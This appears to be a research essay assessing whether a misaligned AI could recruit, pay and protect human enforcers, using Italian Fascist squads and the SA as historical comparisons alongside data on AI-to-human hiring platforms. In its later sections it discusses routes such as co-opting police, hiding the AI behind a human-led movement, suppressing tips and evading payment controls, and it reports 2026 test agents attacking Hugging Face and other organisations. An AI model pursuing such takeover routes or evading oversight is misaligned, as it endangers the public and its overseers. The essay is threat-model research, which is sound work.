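Veterans made up a sixth of Weimar Germany's population, an unusually large pool of candidates, so ten people chosen at random would have included at least one about 84 per cent of the time. If only one person in fifty is a veteran, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. An AI wouldn't have to choose at random and would need only one person with the right experience for each group, but that person would also have to live in the right place and be willing to accept lasting danger. Each requirement rules out most of the people who meet the others, unless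 military experience itself makes people much more willing, and Koenig's evidence on veterans gives little reason to expect that.

Trained people would also be harder to fool. A former officer can tell when a plan is bad, and he is likely to ask who made it and what happens to him if it fails. He may still have friends in the army or the police. Recruiting an existing armed group would save the AI from training anyone, but the group would already have its own commander and enemies.

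If the AI does find a former officer and he agrees to train nine others, they will probably be loyal to him rather than to the AI, because he will teach them in person and be beside them the first time they are frightened.

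## Pay, food and shelter

A former officer and nine trainees would need a place to meet and something to live on. The SA had this problem on a large scale because most of its men had no wages.

### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who want the same thing often fail to work for it. When a squad drove the Socialist mayor out of a Po Valley town, a shopkeeper who hated the mayor gained as much by staying home as a student did by joining the squad. One extra man would seldom have changed the outcome. If the shopkeeper considered only his own interests, he would leave the risk to others, and if everyone reasoned as he did, there would be no squad. Olson argued that large groups overcome this free-rider problem by forcing people to take part or by offering selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to those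 who take part.

Olson's argument can't fully explain why people join movements. The Freedom Summer volunteers went to Mississippi without pay, and some people join a dangerous cause because they would be ashamed to stay at home. Shame and friendship could count as selective incentives too, but if every motive counts as an incentive, the theory explains very little. Olson's argument is still useful for material benefits such as food or money, which can draw people into a movement only if those who stay away don't get them.

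### Beds, soup and cigarettes

According to Reichardt, 60 to 80 per cent of SA men were unemployed, and the rate was far above the local average in every place historians have studied. One 20-year-old in Sturm 33 lived on welfare payments of four marks a week. A man in his position could move into an SA hostel for a nominal rent, and Berlin had around fifty of these hostels at the end of 1931. The SA also ran kitchens that served cheap or free meals, made partly with food from sympathisers, and its members paid into a fund that compensated the injured.

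Sturm 33 had its own hostel from November 1930. Hans Maikowski, the unit's second leader, lived next to the dormitories, and residents had to pass his room to reach the kitchen. He could watch them, drill them and call them out at any hour. A resident who stopped taking part would presumably have lost his place to live and his friends. The city closed the hostel in October 1931 because the men stored weapons there and kept brawling.

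The SA was chronically short of money. In February 1931 Walter Stennes, who commanded it in Berlin and eastern Germany, complained to Röhm that some Berlin regiments were more than 67 per cent unemployed and needed help from the party. The men paid many of the costs themselves, including the cost of their uniforms. Daniel Siemens's *Stormtroopers* (2017) describes how a Dresden cigarette company gave the SA a share of its sales from 1929, and how SA leaders pressed their men to smoke only its brands. Some of the SA's income therefore came from cigarettes bought by its own members who were on welfare.

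The SA could afford hundreds of thousands of men because it paid hardly any of them. It offered beds and soup, which cost little but mattered a great deal to someone living on four marks a week.

### Why unemployment was not enough

When a court asked Konrad Domning, a 19-year-old locksmith's apprentice, why he had joined Sturm 33, he replied that his boss had gone broke, winter had come and he had no apprenticeship. Reichardt finds this explanation accurate but incomplete. He treats unemployment as an opportunity for the SA, not as a sufficient cause of its rise.

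Most unemployed men did not join the SA. Germany had more than five million registered unemployed in August 1932, when the SA had about 445,000 members. If 70 per cent of those members were out of work, the SA had recruited only about 6 per cent of the unemployed. Some of the others joined the Communists, whose members were also mostly jobless, but the great majority joined no fighting force.

The SA's unemployment rate also looks less extraordinary next to that of other young men. In Berlin in 1933, 45 per cent of working men aged 20 to 25 had no job, compared with about 30 per cent of all workers. If 45 per cent is the right comparison, an unemployed young man was roughly two to five times as likely to be in the SA as an employed one. That is still a big difference, but some men had lost their jobs because of the SA. (The dates and places don't match exactly, so the calculation is rough.)

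Reichardt adds two causes unrelated to wages. Many young men had grown up with war games and war films and wanted a soldier's comradeship. As the older nationalist paramilitary groups declined, few organisations besides the SA could offer it. Unemployment also left these men with empty days and a grievance. The SA, and sometimes the Communists, filled the days with marches and told the men whom to blame.

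A recession might therefore give an AI many people who need help, but it wouldn't give them a reason to fight for the AI.

### Landowners' money and control of work

In provinces such as Ferrara and Bologna, landowners' associations paid for much of the Fascists' early expansion. The landowners had their own free-rider problem, since each would gain from weaker unions whether or not he contributed. An association could address this by collecting from all its members. Many squad members were students or came from better-off families, so they depended on this money much less than the stormtroopers depended on their hostels.

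The squads' control over other people's work probably helped the movement more than any wage did. Socialist unions and labour exchanges had decided who got hired in much of the Po Valley. Ebner explains that once the squads had broken these organisations, the Fascists forced labourers into syndicates, new unions that the Fascists ran but called politically neutral. Landowners then hired through the syndicates, so a labourer who stayed loyal to his old union risked having no work. The historian Paul Corner describes in *Fascism in Ferrara* (1975) how the Fascists also got landowners to rent some land to labourers. There was far too little for everyone, but the hope of renting some gave people another reason to desert the Socialists.

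The jobs and the land belonged to the landowners, but the Fascists gained influence over both by using force to destroy the organisation that had controlled hiring. People who joined a syndicate under this pressure added to the movement's numbers, but few would have become enforcers.

An AI without a squad couldn't copy that sequence. But an AI that screened job applications for many employers might favour its followers without violence. It would have to keep selecting people who could do the job, or the employers would replace it.

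### Rich groups and poor groups

Money can also attract the wrong people. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argues that how a rebel group starts out shapes who joins it. He compares groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, using interviews with nearly 200 combatants and civilians.

A rebel leader can't tell who is committed and who only claims to be. If he can pay people at once, both kinds will join, and the opportunists will join faster. If he can offer only a share in a distant victory, opportunists stay away. Those who join believe in the cause and trust him to keep his word, usually because they share a community or a set of beliefs with him. A rich group could in theory also screen out opportunists, but recruits who know it has money expect to be paid, and hiring is a quicker way to grow.

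| Group | What it had at the start | What Weinstein found |
|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army, Uganda | Little money, strong local and political ties | Committed recruits, discipline, selective violence |
| Renamo, Mozambique | Backing from Rhodesia and later South Africa | Weak discipline, widespread abuse of civilians |
| Shining Path, Peru (national organisation) | Little money, a network built on ideology | Committed recruits, tight control |
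| Shining Path in the Upper Huallaga valley | Income from the coca trade | More opportunists, looser discipline |

The comparison within Shining Path is the most persuasive, because both branches claimed the same ideology. But the argument has several problems. Renamo abducted many of its fighters, who were neither opportunists nor believers. Shining Path's committed members massacred villagers, so commitment doesn't guarantee restraint. Four cases also can't rule out that groups with little discipline were the ones that sought plunder or a foreign sponsor.

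The political scientist Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín has pointed out that Colombia's FARC guerrillas earned a great deal from drugs but paid their fighters no wages, forbade them to loot for themselves and demanded long service. Even a rich organisation can apparently keep out opportunists if its members stay poor.

The Italian squads fit Weinstein's theory only partly. They had wealthy backers, yet Ebner describes their violence as selective and calibrated. He also says the violence continued after the Socialists had lost, some of it over petty feuds and personal rivalries, which is closer to what Weinstein would expect from people with motives of their own. In Germany, SA membership grew about ninefold between August 1932 and April 1934. Hitler took office during that period, and membership might then help a man's prospects. Some of the growth came from absorbing other organisations, but many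 of the new men had stayed away while membership demanded sacrifices.

An AI with a large bank balance and no community would start out more like Renamo than like the Ugandan rebels. It could pay on the first day, but few people would trust its promise of a reward after it had taken control. It might earn some trust by keeping smaller promises for months, and an AI could easily be that patient. It could also follow the FARC and spend money on housing and equipment while paying no wages. But the FARC could execute deserters, and its fighters lived in camps where their commanders could watch them.

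### A marketplace for hiring people

In early 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents or people can hire someone for physical tasks. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, early offers included $100 for standing in a crowded place with a sign that said an AI had paid for it. The site's suggested tasks now include inspecting a shop, collecting a package and documenting an event, and it claims to have more than 787,000 worker profiles.

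Sign-ups on Rent-a-Human have always far outnumbered jobs. Shortly after the launch, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported claims of 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents. The site soon claimed 377,000 users and more than 11,000 paid tasks, according to Wilkins's *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*. Many of the postings came from people looking for work.

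Even the number of tasks was probably misleading. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the public postings on 20 February and found 303. A single posting can ask for hundreds of people, and the 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total, exactly the number of "total bounties" on the homepage. By then the site claimed 539,000 workers, about 45 for each place.

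Requesters had filled only 0.8 or 2.4 per cent of the places, depending on which of Mehta and Deshkumar's conflicting totals is used. Requesters had marked 37 postings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker. The median offer was $25 per person. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a requester had asked, and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

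The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers did no better, earning nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to an AI company, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which put him off. Every task he tried was advertising for AI startups. ITC.ua's *Журналист два дня работал на ИИ с платформы RentAHuman*, a Russian-language account of the same test, adds that the site's link to bank accounts kept failing, so he could receive payment only through a cryptocurrency wallet. ITC.ua also links to a story about an American who earned $100 through the site, so at least some work seems to have been paid.

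By the end of May there were more postings, but little more evidence of finished work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Two rival sites were nearly empty. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the 981. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, almost half required physical action, and in 31 per cent the requester asked workers to prove their identity. Only 72 had a label identifying the requester as an agent or bot, and these came from 20 display names. The labels don't show whether a human was behind the request, and the listings don't show whether anyone did the work or got paid.

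These data suggest that plenty of people will register to work for an AI, or at least for a website that claims to offer such work. They are weaker evidence of what labor a determined AI could hire, because many requesters were advertising or joking, and one that paid promptly might fill its jobs easily. But even a reliable requester would be hiring people for errands, and neither dataset shows how workers would respond to an offer of money to hurt somebody.

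### Who is liable

Paying strangers also raises the question of who goes to prison. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers what would happen if an AI agent organised a crime by hiring people who didn't know what their work was for. Krook works mainly from English law, which treats someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime as an innocent agent. In an old case Krook describes, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the man of murder but not his wife, who hadn't known about the poison.

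The law can deal with that case because there is a guilty person behind the innocent one. If an AI takes the husband's place, the law has nobody there to convict, because an AI is not a legal person and can't have criminal intent. Krook goes through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired person would be liable:

| Scenario | User | AI | Developer | Hired person |
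|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| A user deliberately has the agent commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

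Of the twenty combinations, Krook counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. Five of those nine are the AI itself, counted once in each scenario, so the total is less worrying than it sounds. The tally also gives every combination the same weight, although some would be far more common than others. And when one party isn't liable, another may still be.

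The first scenario is the closest to a misaligned AI, and in it only the hired person might be convicted. Krook expects the developer to escape conviction because nobody could foresee what the agent would do. That defence may weaken as incidents accumulate, since Krook accepts that risks become more foreseeable as the public learns about them. He proposes strict liability (guilt without proof of intent or carelessness) for users and hired people where a risk is common knowledge, and for developers whose systems cause large-scale harm. He also suggests that hired people should have a duty to take reasonable care when an AI gives them work. Strict liability could be harsh on someone who took a $25 errand in good faith, whereas under the duty of care a court would at least consider whether he should have been suspicious.

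The gap in the law is smaller for an enforcement apparatus, though, because an enforcer knows he is using force and so can't claim to be an innocent agent, whoever hired him. Krook notes that the police also have a strong incentive to pursue the hired person when he is the only human they can identify. An AI's enforcers would therefore bear all the legal risk and would probably want much more than $25.

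### Getting money and keeping it

According to Krook, an agent can hire people once a user gives it a payment card or a login. This is the easiest source of money and one of the easiest to cut off, because the user can read the statement and cancel the card. An AI might also do useful work for pay or ask supporters for money.

Donations would support few recruits. An AI raised 21.3 pence per person for Save the Children. At that rate, a million conversations would bring in only £213,000, even if people gave their own money as readily as a study bonus. That would support about ten recruits for a year at £20,000 each, whereas the 100 recruits in the earlier hypothetical estimate would need £2 million every year. The SA's finances worked because its men lived on welfare and bought their own uniforms. The less committed an AI's followers were, the more money it would need, but with followers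 as committed as the SA's it would need far less than £2 million.

An AI would also have trouble keeping its money. Banks generally have to establish who owns an account, and an AI can't own one, so a person or company would have to hold it. The account holder could take the money, and the AI couldn't sue. Cryptocurrency avoids some of this, since anyone or anything with the secret key controls the funds. But workers need ordinary money for rent, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency usually check identities. Payments on public networks also leave a record that investigators can follow, and the companies that issue the main stablecoins (tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze users' tokens.

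The hiring platforms could also intervene. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the 303 postings, some of which sought help with fraud or impersonation. The rules flagged 52 postings, only one of which was harmless. The researchers wrote the rules after studying these postings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and a careful requester could evade them by changing the wording. RentAHuman had apparently not introduced even these checks.

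None of these barriers would reliably stop a single small payment. A payroll is more vulnerable because it sends money to the same people every month, and any bank, exchange or platform along the way can interrupt it.

### From errands to obedience

People can obey an employer for years, even when they dislike the instructions, because they need the next wage. An AI that paid well and on time might gain some of the same influence. It could begin with harmless errands and learn who was reliable.

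But employees mostly obey only lawful orders. Someone who photographs shops every week for pay has shown that he is punctual, but he may well refuse when first asked to threaten a shopkeeper. Russia's paid saboteurs show that some people will commit crimes for strangers' money, though most carried out only one operation for their handlers.

The RentAHuman listings show little sign of lasting relationships. YeckehZaare found that 19 per cent of the real tasks asked for work, availability or proof on more than one occasion. The share was 39 per cent among tasks labelled as coming from an agent or bot, but excluding a single display name reduced it to 8 per cent. Even repeated work is very different from living in a hostel with one's commander.

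The police could also offer an AI's recruits a reward or a lighter sentence for informing, and a rival could offer them more money. A stormtrooper who informed on his Sturm would have betrayed his friends and might have lost his bed. A man who works for an AI only because it pays him has much less to lose, and he can sell what he knows as soon as somebody makes a better offer.

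## Tolerance by police, courts and elites

An informer endangers a private force only if the police act on what he tells them. In much of northern Italy in 1921, the police knew who the squad members were and let them carry on. The squads would have had little chance against an army that meant to stop them. Franzosi cites the historian Adrian Lyttelton, who argued that nobody can seize a modern state by force unless the army or police carry out the coup themselves or the government's forces have lost the will to resist.

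### Police, prefects and judges in Italy

Saluppo describes how the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, helped the squads prepare for some of the riskier raids. A few hours beforehand, they searched the homes of socialists and their sympathisers for anything the occupants could use as a weapon, including pitchforks and the tools peasants used to slaughter pigs in winter. When the squads arrived in their lorries, the victims had little left to defend themselves with.

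Franzosi tried to measure how common such help was by coding nearly 38,000 articles from two party newspapers and counting reports in which the police helped somebody or failed to intervene. In the Socialist paper *Avanti!*, Fascists benefited 311 times, Socialists 14 times and other workers 13 times. A Socialist paper had a strong motive to report police favouring Fascists. Franzosi takes some reassurance from the Fascists' own paper, which showed the same bias, but there Fascists benefited only 15 times, compared with 13 for Socialists and 11 for workers.

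The police's own figures are better evidence. Up to 8 May 1921, they arrested more Socialists than Fascists in most cities. That alone might reflect who had broken the law, although by then the Fascists were running a campaign of violence and the Socialists were not. The police also chose whether to arrest a suspect or charge him and leave him free, and those choices are more revealing. They arrested more Socialists than they charged and left free in 41 cities, and did the reverse in only 15. The pattern for Fascists was almost the opposite.

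Many policemen and officers sided with the squads out of conviction. Socialists had opposed the war and insulted men in uniform, while the Fascists praised both. Giovanni Giolitti, the Liberal prime minister, told local authorities to act against Fascist violence, but most of them ignored him. But according to the anti-Fascist writer Angelo Tasca, whom Franzosi cites, Giolitti's justice minister invited judges in late 1920 to stall cases against Fascists.

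The squads also learned to use the prefects, who represented the government in each province. After the Socialists won the local election in Bologna in November 1920, Fascists provoked a clash in which ten socialists died. The prefect then dissolved the elected council and installed a commissioner. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as a template for attacks on other Socialist councils, which squads continued until the councillors resigned or the disorder grew so bad that the prefect removed them. A prefect didn't have to sympathise with Fascism for this to work, as long as he treated the disorder as a reason to replace the council.

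Although the Fascists had been defying his government's orders, Giolitti included them in his National Bloc, an electoral alliance with Liberals and conservatives, for the election of May 1921. He hoped to defeat the Socialists, who had been weakened by squad violence and a recent split. The Fascists entered parliament as the government's allies, but the Socialists kept most of their seats, and Giolitti resigned that summer without a majority.

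During the March on Rome in October 1922, Prime Minister Luigi Facta wanted to send troops against about 25,000 Blackshirts. The king refused, and Facta resigned. Nobody knows whether the soldiers would have fired, because they were never sent.

### How much the fear of socialism explains

Acemoglu and colleagues provide the best estimate of how far fear of socialism helped the Fascists. Because a left-wing town might both vote Socialist and resist Fascism, they count only the Socialist support that wartime deaths predict. The published version of the study (2022) covers 5,775 municipalities and estimates what the Socialists' overall gain of 15.6 percentage points since 1913 did for the Fascists:

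| Outcome | Estimated effect of the Socialist gain | Average across municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Fascist violence, 1920–22 | +0.036 incidents per 1,000 people | 0.04 |
| Chance of a local Fascist branch, 1921 | +7.9 percentage points | 14.5% |
| Fascist vote, 1921 | +1.3 percentage points | 5.1% |
| Fascist vote, 1924 | +8 percentage points | 61.9% |

On these figures, the reaction to socialism accounts for most of the violence but only a small part of the 1924 vote. The estimates are imprecise. The one for violence is about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. By 1924 the Fascists were in government and their squads were intimidating voters, so the vote partly reflects coercion. When Acemoglu and colleagues predicted the Socialist vote from Spanish flu deaths or from a drought, the results were weaker, and neither method showed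 a clear link between that vote and violence.

Organised landowners seem to have made the reaction to Socialist gains stronger. Where landowners had an association, a Socialist gain led to a larger increase in squad violence, Fascist branches and the Fascist vote of 1921. Large donations to the Fascist party were also more likely where the Socialist vote and the local elite were both strong. However, places with a landowner association may have differed from the rest in other ways.

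The study measures support for the Fascists and provides little direct evidence about the police. A frightened landowner might have paid for a squad even where the local Carabinieri did their duty. But the study suggests that the squads were most active where influential people had a reason to want them.

### Employers who could manage without squads

Fear alone does not explain elite support for the Fascist squads. Turin's industrialists had reason to be afraid in September 1920, when workers occupied their factories and Red Guards kept watch from the roof of Fiat's largest plant. Giolitti infuriated employers by declining to clear the workers out by force. Yet Fascism was slow to gain ground in the industrial north-west.

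Franzosi argues that industrialists had less need of Fascist violence because the economy was already weakening their workers. Unemployment rose from late 1920, and workers who feared for their jobs went on strike less. In spring 1921 Fiat locked out its workforce and reopened on its own terms. Franzosi's newspaper data contain hardly any cases of industrial employers taking part in Fascist violence. Employers gave money, which newspapers would seldom have reported, but generally kept their distance.

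Turin was also difficult to attack. *Working Class Defence Organization, Anti-Fascist Resistance and the Arditi del Popolo* (Sonnessa, 2003) describes working-class districts where families shared balconies and washing facilities and men met in neighbourhood clubs. Many young men there joined the Arditi del Popolo, an anti-Fascist paramilitary movement that appeared in the summer of 1921. Fascist squads did attack the city, and burned the trade unions' headquarters in April 1921. Residents' resistance, as well as employers' lack of interest, may therefore help explain the squads' slow progress.

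### Courts and governments in Germany

German courts were lenient towards right-wing killers before the SA had grown large. In *Vier Jahre politischer Mord* (1922), the statistician and pacifist Emil Julius Gumbel attributed 354 political murders since 1919 to the right and 22 to the left. He counted 326 unpunished murders by the right and four by the left. Gumbel was a campaigner, but the justice ministry checked his cases and largely confirmed them. A Munich court was similarly lenient towards Hitler after his putsch. In 1924 it declined to deport him to Austria and gave him five years, the minimum sentence for high treason, but he was free by Christmas that year.

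Some courts were stricter. Members of Sturm 33 went to prison, and in August 1932 a special court sentenced five stormtroopers to death for killing a Communist sympathiser at his home in the village of Potempa. Chancellor Franz von Papen's government commuted the sentences to life imprisonment, and the Nazis released the men in 1933.

Politicians also undid the most serious attempt to suppress the SA. The national government banned it on 13 April 1932 at the urging of Wilhelm Groener, the minister of defence and the interior. General Kurt von Schleicher, the army's chief political operator, worked against Groener because he saw the stormtroopers as potential recruits for an army that the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men, and because he wanted Nazi support for a more right-wing government. Groener gave up the defence ministry in May, and the government fell at the end of the month.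 Papen, whom Schleicher had helped choose, lifted the ban in mid-June so that the Nazis would tolerate his cabinet.

On 17 July a Nazi march through working-class streets in Altona, next to Hamburg, ended with 18 people dead. Three days later, Papen cited the disorder when he removed Prussia's Social Democrat-led government and took control of the Prussian police. The prefect of Bologna had done much the same on a smaller scale. Both officials used violence that the movement had helped to cause as grounds for removing its opponents from office.

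The ban lasted only two months, so it is poor evidence on whether bans work. It evidently did the SA little lasting harm, since by August the force had twice as many men as it had the previous November.

In December 1932 the German parliament passed an amnesty for many political offences, which returned experienced fighters to the SA a few weeks before Hitler became chancellor. But the Nazis, Communists and Social Democrats all voted for it because they all had supporters in prison, so the amnesty shows less favouritism than Papen's decisions do.

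### Five defeats

These examples all come from movements that won, so they can't show whether tolerance made the difference. Five defeats provide a better test.

In Munich in November 1923, Hitler expected the authorities to join his attempt to seize power. Gustav von Kahr, who governed Bavaria with emergency powers, and the local commanders of the army and police also despised the republic, and had discussed a march on Berlin themselves. Hitler took them captive in a beer hall on 8 November, and they promised to support him. Once free, they turned on him. The next day, state police fired on his column of about 2,000 marchers and scattered it within minutes. Four policemen and more than a dozen of Hitler's followers died. Ordinary citizens played almost no part in stopping him.

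Both the state and the public fought back at Sarzana, a town near the Tuscan coast. On 21 July 1921, squads from all over Tuscany went there to free jailed Fascists. According to A Path to Lunch (2016), a blog about the area, they demanded the prisoners, the right to occupy the town, and the surrender of a Carabinieri lieutenant they disliked. The Carabinieri captain, Guido Jurgens, refused. Engelmann (1992) explains in *Provinzfaschismus in Italien* that the squads were unprepared for this because police had so often held back during their raids. Somebody fired (accounts disagree about who), and Jurgens's men shot back.

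Six Fascists died from that exchange at the railway station. Others fled into the countryside, where the Arditi del Popolo and armed peasants killed nine more. Another died on a train, bringing the total to 16. The Carabinieri broke the attack, but local residents killed more of the attackers than the Carabinieri did.

Mussolini saw Sarzana as a sign that public opinion might be turning, and in August he signed a truce with the Socialists over the objections of many provincial leaders. But the defeat strengthened the Fascists around nearby Carrara. The day after it, about 15 of them entered a suburb with a list of names and killed two workers. The owners of the marble businesses and local Liberals then united behind the Fascists. The government had sent a police inspector who blamed the squads and persuaded some armed left-wingers to go home, but it soon removed him. Engelmann concludes that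 the labour movement could hold out only where the authorities left it some legal room to defend itself and prosecuted at least some Fascist crimes.

During a general strike in August 1922, thousands of squad members under Italo Balbo, the Fascist boss of Ferrara, tried to take Parma's working-class districts. Residents and the Arditi del Popolo, led by the Socialist deputy Guido Picelli, held the barricades for several days. Popular resistance decided the outcome, but it helped that the army didn't clear the barricades for the Fascists. The squads left once the military had taken charge of the city. Sonnessa notes that the Arditi del Popolo seem to have done best in towns such as Parma, Bari and Livorno, where anarchists and revolutionary trade unionists had a strong following and the factions of the left found it easier to cooperate. The successful defense of Parma didn't stop Mussolini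 from becoming prime minister less than three months later.

Finland's Lapua movement had powerful supporters from the start. It formed in 1929 to fight communism, and its members abducted opponents and drove many of them to the Soviet border. Parliament met its main demand in 1930 by outlawing Communist activity. That October, men linked to the movement kidnapped a former president, and the movement lost much conservative sympathy. In February 1932, armed supporters gathered at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, and demanded that the government resign. President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, a conservative whom the movement had helped elect, ordered the leaders' arrest, secured the army's loyalty and told the other men over the radio to go home. They did, with almost no bloodshed, and the authorities dissolved the movement under a law it had campaigned for. The state won here too, but it probably avoided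 a fight because the rebels respected Svinhufvud.

Romania's Iron Guard had shared power with General Ion Antonescu since September 1940. When he moved to curb it in January 1941, its men rose up in Bucharest and murdered more than a hundred Jews in a pogrom. The army crushed the revolt in about three days. Hitler, who had troops in Romania, backed Antonescu over his fellow fascists because he wanted a stable ally with oil and a working army.

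In Munich, Finland and Romania, the movements turned against people who had tolerated or helped them and who still commanded loyal troops. The Fascist squads took the same risk in October 1922 and succeeded because the king wouldn't use his troops against them. Five defeats are too few to establish a rule, and other cases might differ. But none of the private forces considered here beat a state that had decided to fight, and the two towns where armed civilians helped defeat the squads were under Fascist rule soon afterwards.

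### What an elite might gain from an AI's followers

An AI recruiting enforcers would therefore need someone with influence over the police to let them operate. The most obvious motive for allowing this is a shared enemy. If the AI's followers attacked strikers or a rival party, some influential people might be glad of it, whatever they thought of AI. But the AI would need an existing fear as strong as the fear of socialism was, and elites with no safer way to get what they wanted. Most large employers today are more like Turin's industrialists than the landowners who paid for squads. They can dismiss people, close a site or go to court, and being linked to a beating could ruin them.

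The company that runs the AI, its investors and its business customers would want it to keep running. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* predicts that elites will come to favor an AI partly for reasons like these. But wanting a product to stay on the market isn't a reason to tolerate violence by its admirers. The company would come under suspicion as soon as they attacked someone, so it would have a strong incentive to disown them and change the model. Commercial interest seems more likely to delay action against an AI, since managers may be slow to believe evidence that would force them to withdraw a profitable product.

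Officials might also protect the followers without knowing that an AI was involved. If the movement looked like an ordinary nationalist or religious one with human leaders, a sympathetic police chief would judge it by its cause. This is probably the most plausible way for an AI's followers to gain real tolerance, because no official would have to favour an AI. But the protection would be fragile, because officials who had taken risks for what they thought was a patriotic movement might become its strongest opponents once they learned about the AI.

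An AI could also win over people already in the police or army. The Italian searches suggest that it might not need many, since a few officers who confiscate weapons at the right time can leave a village defenceless. An AI that sorted tips for a police force might play down reports about its own followers, much as the hacked military adviser in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* misleads officers who depend on it. No known case resembles this. Victims could still complain to journalists, lawyers or another police force, so the AI would have to suppress the same story in many places.

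### Why protection might not last

Elites can misjudge a movement they are helping. Giolitti expected parliamentary life to tame the Fascists, and Papen thought he could contain Hitler by serving as his vice-chancellor. An AI's protectors might be just as confident that they could control it.

However, the landowners had good reason to think they would keep their land if the Fascists won. A general or company director who protected the followers of a misaligned AI would be helping something that might want to take control from him as well, and he could not enforce any promise it had made him. He would also have heard the warnings, because leaders of the AI companies have said publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

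An AI would also be easier to act against than Hitler, whose movement survived his months in prison and the ban on the SA. Whoever controls the computers an AI runs on can switch it off, provided they know which system is responsible and it has no copies elsewhere. Its followers would remain at large, and some might carry on without it, but they would lose whatever money and coordination it provided, perhaps before they had built an organisation that could last.

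Modern surveillance makes secrecy harder. A convoy of lorries driving to a village at night would now pass cameras that read number plates, and the men's phones would record where they had been. That is a serious problem for a force without friends in authority, but much less of one if the police have decided to tolerate the force. The Carabinieri who searched houses before a raid already knew it was coming, so better information wouldn't have changed what they did. Friendly officers could even use today's tools to locate the movement's opponents.

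### Responses to the incidents of 2026

Companies and governments have some experience responding to AI agents that break rules, but not to agents with human followers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI was the company best placed to stop the agents, but according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), it didn't discover until 20 July, about a week after the attack, that they were probably its own. It then moved to contain them.

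OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some disruption after tracing harm to their own systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses count against the idea that a company will overlook anything a profitable AI does. But they were short, and OpenAI began releasing a more capable model on 3 September. Interrupting training also costs much less than withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

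The American government's response was milder. A senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of September, covering internal controls and outside auditors.

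None of this shows whether police, courts and elites would tolerate attacks as they did in Italy. Many Italian policemen, judges and landowners already wanted the squads' victims out of the way, whereas no influential group wanted to see Hugging Face, a respectable business, attacked.

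## Command without a physical leader

Friendly police let the squads and the SA operate but couldn't make these groups obey their leaders. Mussolini and Hitler both faced armed followers who refused orders, even though both men could argue with them in person.

### Mussolini and the ras

Mussolini and the Socialists signed a truce, the Pact of Pacification, on 3 August 1921, after the defeat at Sarzana. The ras had little to gain from it, because their power in the provinces came from the squads, and the landowners who paid for the squads wanted the unions broken.

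On 16 August the Fascists of Bologna rejected the pact, according to a chronology from the University of Pennsylvania. Posters called Mussolini a traitor to Fascism, and several local branches, including the one in Florence, dissolved themselves in protest. His opponents said he hadn't created the movement and that it could get along without him. Dino Grandi and Italo Balbo, the leading Fascists of Bologna and Ferrara, went to the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio, who had led an armed nationalist occupation of Fiume. They encouraged him to lead a march on Rome, but he didn't take up the offer.

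Mussolini announced on 18 August that he was resigning from the movement's executive. Eight days later the National Council refused his resignation but let each squad decide whether to observe the pact. He kept his position by letting his followers ignore his policy. In November he abandoned the pact, and the ras accepted him as leader of the new National Fascist Party.

In return, Mussolini chose the men who ran the party's central bodies, which strengthened the national leadership against the ras, as La Civiltà Cattolica's *La fondazione del Partito Nazionale Fascista e i cattolici italiani* explains. The party also absorbed the squads into a militia to replace scattered violence with planned operations, according to DBNL's *Mussolini fascistenleider*. The ras probably came back because they had no better leader, since each was strong in his own province but couldn't give orders in the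 next one.

*Squad Violence* (2014), a chapter in a history of everyday Fascist violence, describes squads that attacked dissident Fascists and continued to use illegal violence after Mussolini took office. At the end of 1924, with his government in crisis over the murder of a Socialist deputy, some thirty militia commanders visited his office and pressed him to crush the opposition. A few days later, he announced what amounted to a dictatorship. Historians disagree about how much the visit influenced him, but the commanders evidently thought they could tell him what to do.

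### Two revolts in Berlin

Hitler's most serious trouble before 1933 came from Walter Stennes, the SA commander in Berlin and eastern Germany. Schuster follows the quarrel step by step. Stennes and his officers wanted places on the party's list of parliamentary candidates and more money for the SA. They were on bad terms with the party's Berlin office and disliked Hitler's insistence on winning power legally. Hitler refused to see a delegation from the Berlin SA that travelled to Munich.

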